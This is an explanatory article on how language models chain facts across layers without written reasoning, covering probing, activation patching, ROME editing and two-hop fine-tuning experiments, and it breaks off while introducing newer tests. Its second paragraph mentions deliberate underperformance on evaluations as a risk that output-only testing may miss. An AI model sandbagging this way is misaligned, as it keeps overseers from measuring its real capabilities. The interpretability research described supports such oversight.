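# Multi-hop reasoning inside language models: how facts are combined across layers

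## What a hop is, and what it means to combine facts across layers

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multi-hop reasoning means chaining two or more facts together to reach an answer. For example, to complete the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, though Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Language models often complete such prompts immediately, in this case with "Austin" and no mention of Texas. Researchers call this latent reasoning if the network works through the middle step internally, and much of their work is on whether it does. If it does, a harder question is how a result from one part of the network becomes the input of the right operation in another part.

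This matters for AI oversight because people can't check a model's unwritten reasoning by reading its output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that testing only inputs and outputs may miss dangerous behaviour, such as deliberate underperformance on an evaluation.

### Hops and bridge entities

A hop is one factual step from an entity, through a relation, to another entity. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat each relation as a function, so that state(Dallas) = Texas. For this to work each entity must have one clear result, and they keep to facts where the result is the only one or the best known. The Dallas question then has five parts:

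| Symbol | In the Dallas question | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e₀ | Dallas | subject |
| r₁ | state containing | first relation |
| e₁ | Texas | bridge entity |
| r₂ | capital of | second relation |
| e₂ | Austin | answer |

A question with k hops has the form eₖ = rₖ(… r₂(r₁(e₀))), and every entity between e₀ and eₖ is a bridge. "The river through the capital of the state containing Dallas" has three hops and two bridges, Texas and Austin.

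The formula describes the question, but the network may compute the answer some other way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-Order Inversion* that it is unclear whether a model breaks the query into single steps or encodes the composed relation, "capital of the state containing", as one unit. The model might also have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, since the two cities often appear together in text. Such a link is a shortcut, meaning a route to the right answer that bypasses the bridge. A model can use several routes at once, and a correct answer alone does not show which ones it used.

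Most of the difficulty in combining facts lies with those stored in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. If the prompt states that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, the model only has to connect them. When the prompt states neither, both facts have to come from the weights.

### What a transformer does with the question

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the account that interpretability researchers mostly use comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model splits the prompt into tokens, each with its own position, and turns each token into a vector. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. A stack of layers then updates it. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), and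 each block reads from the stream and adds its output back:

u = h + attention(h and the streams at earlier positions)

h′ = u + MLP(u)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer and h′ is the stream as it leaves. (The formulas omit a rescaling step.) The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, each of which copies information from the streams at the current or earlier positions into the stream at the current one. Each head uses different weights to determine which positions it copies from and what it copies. The MLP block works within a single position and transforms what is already there. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes that vector as the only state from which the model can produce the next token, so anything worked out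 at "Dallas" has to reach the position of "is" to affect the answer.

A two-hop computation could then work roughly like this. MLP layers add information about Texas at the position of "Dallas". Attention heads copy that information to the position of "is", along with a representation of "capital". Later MLP layers use the two together to produce "Austin". This route is a hypothesis, and Anthropic's researchers have since traced how one of their own models answers the question.

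The number of layers per token is fixed. GPT-3 runs every token, easy or hard, through the same 96 layers. Each layer also has its own weights. Suppose the link from Texas to Austin is stored only in the MLP of layer 10, and Texas does not appear in the residual stream until layer 20. The model has both facts but cannot chain them, because nothing flows back down to layer 10 while it is computing the same token. This ordering problem does not arise with a single hop. Writing "Texas" out removes it, because the written token starts at the first layer and passes through all of them, including layer 10.

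### Features and superposition

"Information about Texas" needs a more exact meaning. Researchers usually assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations (the vectors that the network computes as it runs), and they call such a direction a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as a weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is that feature's strength. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, or dimensions in its residual stream. It can do so through superposition, which uses directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Superposition causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear slightly active as well. Interference is less of a problem if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at any one time.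 In a toy network with five features and two dimensions, training on dense features produced a model that kept the two most important and dropped the rest. With sparse features, the network packed extra ones into the same two dimensions.

In an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two features that are each either 0 or 1. A decoder that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes a mistake only when both are on, because h is then 0, as it is when both are off. If each feature is on independently in 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. A purely linear decoder does much worse, never accounting for more than half of the variance of either feature. A linear test can therefore miss a feature that the network's own nonlinear layers could recover.

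Superposition is also why single neurons are poor labels for concepts. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train separate tools to extract the features.

### Binding, and three questions that share a name

The model has to use Texas correctly as well as represent it somewhere in its activations. Part of this problem is called binding, which means linking each entity to its role. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a prompt in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked about Bob, the model has to answer Bangkok, even though the prompt mentions both countries. Bob is paired with Thailand only in this prompt, so the link must be in the activations rather than the weights.

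Researchers found that in LLaMA-30B the two members of a pair, here a person's name and a country, carry matching marker vectors, which they call binding IDs. When they swapped the markers on the two countries, accuracy on the two people fell from 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.00 and 0.03. When they also swapped the markers on the names, so that the original pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Replacing the markers with random vectors had almost no effect on accuracy. But a later paper, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), reports that models rely on a pair's position mainly for the first and last pairs in a list, and more on other mechanisms for those in the middle.

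The Dallas question has a different kind of binding problem. The model has to apply "state containing" to Dallas and "capital of" to Texas, but Texas becomes available only partway through the layers. Cross-layer binding is a convenient name for the link that makes a result from earlier layers the input to the right operation in later ones. It is not a settled technical term, and it conflates three questions that require different experiments.

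Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer cancels it. A later layer's ability to use that result depends on how well its input weights match the direction in which the earlier layer wrote. If the second hop happens at another position, attention must also carry the result there. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model in which the bridge entity is strongly present at the first relation's position by layer 5. After layer 5, the probability of the final answer rises at the second relation's position. This timing is consistent with the result moving from the first position to the second, but doesn't prove that it does.

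To combine facts correctly, the model has to select the right intermediate fact and apply the right relation to it. Suppose a prompt says that Ann lives in Miami and Ben lives in Dallas, and asks for the capital of Ben's state. Florida and Texas may both be readable in the later layers, and looking up the capital of Florida gives Tallahassee. If the model selects Texas but looks up its largest city, it gets Houston. Much of this selection probably happens in attention, which some of the best tracing tools don't explain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) maps how features influence one another on a given prompt but holds the attention patterns fixed, so its maps show what information moved between positions but not why it moved.

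It is not always clear whether features at different layers represent the same concept. A tool fitted separately to each layer produces a separate list of features, and researchers must decide which ones match. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that layer-by-layer tools gave a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. A tool whose features can write to many layers at once collapsed that path into features at layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read but may hide steps that the model takes. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments in which some directions drifted from layer to layer, which could mean that several layers build a feature jointly or that later layers amplify one that formed early.

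### Reading an activation, and testing whether the model uses it

The simplest way to look for Texas is to try to read it directly from the model's activations. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property, such as the state, from an activation. The logit lens requires no training. It takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it to vocabulary scores using the same step that the model applies only at the end. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also describes the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer. Yang and colleagues read bridge entities with a method similar to the logit lens. For "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they take the activation at the end of the song title and record the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder".

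A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. It may memorise which words go with which labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control for this, which is to give word types random labels and see whether the probe does as well. Probes can also do well on untrained networks. In chess experiments that Shi and colleagues review, probes on a randomly initialised network scored 0.89 at predicting castling rights, because those rights correlate with the number of moves played.

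Even when a probe detects information that is really present in a model, this does not show that the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports an example in small transformers that process nested brackets. Probes could read the depth of nesting, a distance within the nested structure, and the most recent bracket still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the open bracket made performance collapse. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model had given the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time in one setting, about 37 times the chance rate. In the Dallas case, then, a probe could read Texas even if the model reached its answer through a shortcut that did not use Texas.

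A failed reading is also only weak evidence that information is absent. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that a probe and the model's own output step read along different directions, so an activation can contain information that the model does not yet express. The logit lens uses that output step, so it can miss this information.

To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change its activations while it runs. The main technique is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. For example, researchers could save the activations for the Dallas prompt, run the same prompt with "Miami" in place of "Dallas", and insert a single saved activation into that second run. If the probability of Austin rises sharply, the activation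 carried something that affects the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares several measures of the effect, including the change in the answer's probability and the change in the gap between two answers' scores, and finds that the results are sensitive to such choices.

This version of the experiment is weak evidence about hops because the patched activation might represent the city Dallas, the state Texas or the final answer Austin, and any of the three could change the output to Austin. A better source is a prompt such as "The largest city in the state containing El Paso is", whose answer is Houston. If an activation from that run makes the Miami prompt yield Austin, it is unlikely to have contained the final answer, because neither prompt asks for Austin. The activation could still represent El Paso rather than Texas, so the layer it comes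 from matters.

*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes ablation, which removes a component or a direction, from replacing it with another run's activation. If the model still answers Austin after someone deletes the Texas direction, it may have used a shortcut, or other components may have compensated. If the answer changes, the deletion may also have damaged something unrelated, since directions in superposition overlap.

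Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, a decoder can predict the feature from the activation. Near the top, changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the pathway the researcher proposed. The highest level requires an explanation that correctly predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to build it.

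## One fact recalled: the best-understood case

Completing the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" takes one hop, from the Space Needle to Seattle. Researchers know much more about how models complete prompts like this than about how they answer two-hop questions. In outline, the network gathers facts about the Space Needle while it processes the name, and attention in later layers picks out the city. Most of that outline comes from three papers published in 2022 and 2023. Work from 2025 and 2026 has complicated all three.

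### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a kind of activation patching that they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, they saved every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually lost the answer.
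3. In the restoration run, they added the noise again but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the network continue from there.

The measure of how far one restored activation brings Seattle back is called the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one clean state) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. States near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, also had large effects, which was expected because the model is about to produce the answer there, but the effect at the earlier site was a surprise. Attention never copies from later tokens, so when the subject comes first, as it does here, the state at the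 end of "Needle" can't depend on the words "is in downtown". It must already contain some information about Seattle before the relation appears.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLP and attention blocks separately. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties of it. Attention, they suggested, later copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

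To test this, they edited facts directly with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory that links keys to values. The key k is the pattern of activity that the words "Space Needle" produce, and the value v is what the MLP adds in response. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they searched for a v that makes it answer "Paris", then changed W so that Wk = v while altering its output for other keys as little as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 edits, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% without editing.

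Newer models only partly fit this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. They copied the subject's state after a given layer into every later layer, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, which supports the claim that the subject's state is ready early.

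Hochman and colleagues found no single layer that holds a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent Merkel's representation through a few chosen layers and filled the layers in between with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They then searched for a minimal set of layers that still gave "German". These sets averaged about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and many skipped layers. In more than 80% of cases, a second set, usually longer and deeper, also gave the same answer. They call the idea that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". It is unclear, though, whether models use these second sets without this intervention.

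### Three stages of recall

Causal tracing finds states that matter, but it doesn't track how information moves between tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tracked this by stopping the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of several layers. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, and about as many for GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers. So information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

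They also used the logit lens to examine what the subject's state contains. They took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For comparison, the average of the name's initial vectors in GPT-2 XL had a share of about 4%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP blocks reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

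"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" examines what each block adds at the last token to find where the model selects one attribute out of many. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, at least one attention block added a vector whose top-scoring word was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. When attention did this, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention was not just copying the most prominent entry.

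For the Space Needle, the account goes like this:

1. Early MLPs at the end of "Needle" add many attributes of the building to its state. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is in downtown", to the last token.
3. Upper attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract "Seattle" from the subject's state.

The roles of attention and MLPs are less separate than in the list. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, an attention head's weights already linked the subject to that answer. Some facts therefore seem to be stored in the attention weights as well as in the MLPs. Projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary is also only an approximate way to interpret them, especially in early layers.

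Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several independent mechanisms contribute to the answer and that their outputs add up. The right answer scores highest because the contributions overlap on it, so individual parts can be quite imprecise. In work on athletes, for instance, researchers at Google DeepMind noted that some heads extract a person's sport even when the prompt asks for something else.

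Recall can also take two routes at once. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts whose answer depends on a year given in the prompt. In four models, the year changed the subject's state, which attention heads then read in the usual way. Attention also carried the year directly to the last token, where MLPs used it to favor the right answer. Most queries used both routes, and the two effects added up. So even in one-hop recall, the subject's enriched state can depend on other information in the prompt.

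### A relation as a linear map

The three stages describe where information goes. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked what calculation turns the subject's state into the answer. For some relations, they found, one linear map and a constant do most of the work:

o ≈ W_r s + b_r

Here s is the state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o is the last layer's state at the end of the prompt, which the model converts into its next word. The matrix W_r and the vector b_r are both specific to the relation r. The layers between s and o are highly nonlinear, so it is surprising that this formula works at all.

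Hernandez and colleagues calculated W_r from eight examples of a relation instead of training it. For each example, they computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. W_r is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b_r is the average of what remains, o − W_r s. Because the result underestimated how much o changes between subjects, they also multiplied W_r by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

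They tested 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts. They measured faithfulness, which is how often the map predicts the same first token as the full model on new subjects. The map did this for most subjects in 48% of the relations. Faithfulness was between 84% and 87% for capitals of countries, depending on the wording of the prompt, and between 41% and 46% for people's occupations. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method they tried got above 6%, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly.

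The map also works in reverse as a test of cause. To change Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, they calculated which change to s should produce the required change in o, and made it:

Δs = W_r⁻¹(o_guitar − o_trumpet)

In practice, the edits used an approximate inverse of the map. At the layer that worked best for each relation, they made the intended answer the model's top prediction 81% of the time, averaged over the relations. Another experiment used prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, before asking for the capital. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. Applying the map to the state at "England" gave the true answer 54% of the time, so the fact was often still readable from the subject even when the model did not output it.

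The same uneven pattern appears in newer models. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, measured faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers in OLMo-3-7B. They could largely predict which relations would work without using the relations themselves. From the prompt "… is known for", they estimated which words the subject's state made the model likely to produce. Across 28 relations, how highly these estimates ranked the answer correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear map. So the map may work well mainly when the answer is already prominent in the subject's state. Some high scores also mean little because many of the answers start with the same token. For the relation between people and their universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

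Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, fit a linear probe to the model's answer probabilities instead of using the Jacobian, which they consider a crude approximation. They also find that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the question. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Maps for different relations often extracted the same broad property. For example, the maps from capital city to country and from dish to country both extract something like "country of". W_r therefore looks less like a specific operation that the model could reuse and more like a way to read off one kind of information.

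### Why one hop is easier to study

In a single-hop prompt, researchers know which tokens name the subject and what the answer is, so they know where to add noise and which probability to measure. The model also has only one fact to look up, so restoring a single activation is a reasonable test of whether that activation carries the fact.

In the Dallas and Austin example, researchers don't know in advance at which token or layer Texas should appear, or whether it appears at all. They also need separate tests for whether the model finds Texas, whether it uses Texas to find Austin, and whether some shortcut would have produced Austin anyway.

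### What is still unknown about one hop

Even in this favourable case, nobody has explained in detail how the weights perform the lookup. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. They arrived at a simplified model for athletes with two-token names. The first two attention layers combine the tokens, and then five MLP layers turn the combination into a state from which a linear classifier can read the sport. This simplified model got the sport right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

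The team could not work out how the five MLP layers work internally. One hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into a unique code, and the rest look the code up in a table. If so, a probe should be unable to read the sport during the scrambling, but its accuracy improved steadily through those layers, which ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis. The team stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person. They suspect that there may be little to find. Knowing one athlete's sport barely helps to predict another's, so the network has to memorise each case separately, and nothing in training favours doing that in a way people can read. They advised treating the early layers as a black box that produces facts about an entity, and studying how later layers use those facts. They also cautioned that multi-hop reasoning might not follow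 the same pattern.

It isn't even certain that the MLPs store the facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained small one-layer transformers on invented facts and found that each subject's vector was approximately a sum of its attributes. The MLP only selected the attribute that matched the relation. When they froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, it worked for a completely new set of facts without retraining. Rohweder and colleagues point out that the two designs could coexist in large models, with early layers looking facts up and later layers selecting among them. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, describe the mechanisms of storage as "still unclear", and construct MLPs that store facts by design instead of analyzing trained ones.

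The success of ROME does not settle the question either. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) ran causal tracing on 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

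They made the editing task more like causal tracing by adding noise to the subject and having the edit restore the true answer. Tracing results then partly predicted whether an edit would succeed, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it changes a step the computation has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. An edit could also leave the memory of Seattle intact and write a stronger signal for Paris on top of it. Changing a fact by editing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer stores it. Questions that depend on the changed fact are a harder test.

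### Why the description does not chain

The linear map might seem to offer an easy way to do two hops: apply the map for "state containing" to Dallas, then apply the map for "capital of" to the result. The trouble is that the two maps take the same kind of input and give the same kind of output:

W_state: middle-layer state of a named entity → last-layer state that outputs an answer

W_capital: middle-layer state of a named entity → last-layer state that outputs an answer

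The first map produces a vector that makes the model output the word "Texas". The second map takes as input the kind of vector that the model builds when it reads "Texas", which already includes facts about Texas. The two vectors have the same number of dimensions, so the multiplication is possible, but there is no reason to expect the result to represent Austin.

A toy model with four coordinates makes this concrete. Suppose the coordinates have these meanings, and leave out the constants b_r for now:

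| Coordinate | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | this entity is in Texas |
| 2 | this entity's capital is Austin |
| 3 | output "Texas" |
| 4 | output "Austin" |

The middle-layer state of Dallas is (1, 0, 0, 0), and that of Texas is (0, 1, 0, 0). W_state moves whatever is in coordinate 1 to coordinate 3, and W_capital moves whatever is in coordinate 2 to coordinate 4. Each map works on its own:

W_state (1, 0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1, 0), which outputs "Texas"

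W_capital (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 0, 1), which outputs "Austin"

Chaining them fails:

W_capital W_state (1, 0, 0, 0) = W_capital (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 0, 0)

W_capital reads coordinate 2, which is zero in the output of W_state, so the product of the two matrices is zero. Adding the constant back would give b_capital for every starting city. In a real model the directions overlap somewhat, so the product would not be exactly zero.

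Hernandez and colleagues found some evidence that the two kinds of state differ. For the relation between athletes and their sports, the map worked on subject states from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but its faithfulness collapsed after that. They suggest that later layers discard information about the current word to make room for predicting the next one. If so, even the athlete's own state is no longer a suitable input in late enough layers. They also replaced the subject's state with a last-layer answer state, which did not have the same effect as replacing it with another subject's middle-layer state.

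To repair the chain, the model would need a further step T that turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 0). T has to add the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin, as early MLPs do when "Texas" is in the prompt, and not just change the format. If the model wrote "Texas" out, that would supply T. Otherwise, later layers would have to add the fact. W_state can't show whether they do, because it summarises everything up to the last layer and leaves no layers for a second hop. Researchers could instead fit a map that ends at a middle layer, but they would first have to find where the model represents Texas, if it does so at all.

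The three-stage account has the same problem. Extraction delivers its result to the last token in the upper layers, but enrichment happens in the early layers at the token that names an entity, and no token names Texas.

Enrichment could get around this by adding "the capital of its state is Austin" directly to the vector for Dallas. The model could then answer the two-hop question with a single lookup, treating "capital of the state containing" as one relation. Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how much storage this would take. With R relations, each subject would need R^k attributes for chains of k hops, so ten relations would mean 10 attributes for one hop, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. The alternative in their analysis is to keep the subject vectors small and give each layer an MLP wide enough to look up any fact, which means storing the same facts again for every hop.

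They also proved that a model can't avoid this kind of trade-off if it answers every such question perfectly in one pass. The proof covers random facts and every possible chain of relations, but a real model could do well by handling only the common chains. If the model can write out the intermediate entities, the requirements drop to nearly those of a single hop, and one layer is enough for a chain of any length.

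## Two- and three-step questions answered without written reasoning

Language models can chain two facts without writing out the steps, but it took years to show this convincingly. Early models usually failed at questions that require it, and many of their successes had other explanations.

### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked models two-hop questions along with the two single-hop questions behind each one. They then counted how often a model knew both facts but still got the combined question wrong. They called this share the compositionality gap:

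gap = (both facts known, combined answer wrong) ÷ (both facts known)

If a model knows both facts needed for each of 100 questions but answers only 60 of the questions correctly, the gap between knowing the facts and combining them is 40%. Yang and colleagues recount that larger models improved faster on single facts than on combinations, so the gap did not shrink with size.

Most models do much better on these questions when they can write out the middle step. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example of asking a model for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Models often fail if they have to answer immediately, but they can answer Yoko Ono if they first write that the performer is John Lennon. Researchers call such written reasoning a chain of thought (CoT).

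The gap measures only failures, so it doesn't show how a model reaches its correct answers. In February 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of the two hops inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. They first tested whether describing the bridge entity in a prompt makes that entity easier to read from the model's activations. For example, they changed "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether the score for Stevie Wonder's name rose. By chance, it would rise half the time. At the best layer, it rose in 71% of cases in the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and 78% in the largest (70 billion).

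They also tested whether the model uses the bridge. If x is the activation at some layer and R(x) is the readability score, they moved x slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest:

x′ = x + α∇R(x)

They then checked whether the model's predictions for "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" became more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This comparison works even if the model is wrong about who the mother is. The predictions became more similar in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, again compared with 50% by chance. So unlike the evidence for the first hop, the evidence for the second did not grow with model size.

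In the smallest model, up to 46% of prompts passed both tests, compared with 25% by chance. But the separate pass rates, 0.71 and 0.64, multiply to about 45%, so passing one test apparently didn't make a prompt more likely to pass the other. The second test also counts any improvement, however small, as a pass. Results were much stronger for some kinds of question, such as those asking for the president of the country with a given national anthem, where prompts passed each test more than 80% of the time in all three models.

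### Right answers by the wrong route

Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could get this right without recalling 1984, because Johansson is American and her name often appears near "United States" in its training text. It could also guess the United States, which has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country.

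In November 2024, Yang and the same colleagues published a set of questions designed to exclude both shortcuts. They dropped questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions whose answer a model could guess from the wording or from how common the answer is. They counted only questions for which a model knew both single facts. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year, as in the Johansson question.

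It is not clear why countries are so much easier. The model's representation of a person or city may already include the country prominently, but not a birth year. The 80% is also somewhat uncertain, because nobody can confidently filter training text on this scale. Balesni and colleagues think this prevents strong conclusions about memorisation.

### Teaching models invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the filtering problem by making up facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing models further on new data, in this case about fictional married couples and birthplaces. For example, a model learned from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model was then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

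There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so the models saw examples of the task. The other 243 chains appeared in training only as single facts, and the researchers tested the models on these.

All four models recalled the single facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, the correct city was about as probable as a city that answered another question. So the models had not even partly learned to combine the facts without writing out the steps.

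Two attempts to fix this also failed:

- **Storing the facts in the right order.** If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the second fact would sit before the first in about half of the chains, so the ordering problem can't by itself explain accuracy at chance level. The researchers tested it anyway by training the first fact of each chain into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 and the second into layers 12 to 24.
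- **Rewarding the first hop.** They added a training signal that rewarded Llama 3 for making the bridge entity readable at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions, but it didn't carry over to new ones.

The models did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of reasoning, though, because a model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions both. They also did better when both facts were in the prompt, where attention can read them without any lookup in the weights.

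The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. It had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers then asked it who created Nadia's favourite language. They made 17 datasets of this kind, each with about 20 invented facts, and asked 63 types of question. The model got over 99% of the invented facts right and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning, well above chance.

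This success is decisive evidence, unlike success on real trivia, because Nadia does not exist and the original training text can't link her to Odersky. The fine-tuning data didn't mention Odersky either. Only Scala connects them, so a model that answers correctly more often than chance must have combined the two facts.

It's less certain when the model combined the facts. Fine-tuning might have given Nadia's name a representation similar to Scala's, which would let the model find Odersky with a single lookup. The experiment rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the model did two lookups in sequence.

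Models can combine one invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts, which is also odd. Balesni and colleagues suggest that "Hay" as the output of one lookup may have the wrong form to be the input of the next, the same mismatch that stops two linear maps from chaining. But Scala works, even though it also has to serve as both output and input. Perhaps the original training had already taught the model to use Scala in both roles, while Hay was new to it. The researchers leave the question open, and small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts give different results again.

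Model size and the amount of training also matter. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and the models had to give a birth year. Even the largest models did not reliably beat random guessing among the three years. The largest runs showed early signs of the ability, but these mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Llama 3 8B is about the same size as the largest of these models but was trained on roughly 15 times as much text, which may be why it did better with facts in the prompt.

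### Harder questions, newer models

By January 2026, the best models could answer many two-hop questions immediately. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested them on a new set of questions about real facts. Each one starts with a question whose answer is a number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death. The next hop uses that number to identify an element by its atomic number, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of a prize in 1900 plus that many years. A further hop might ask for the state's flower or the prizewinner's birthday.

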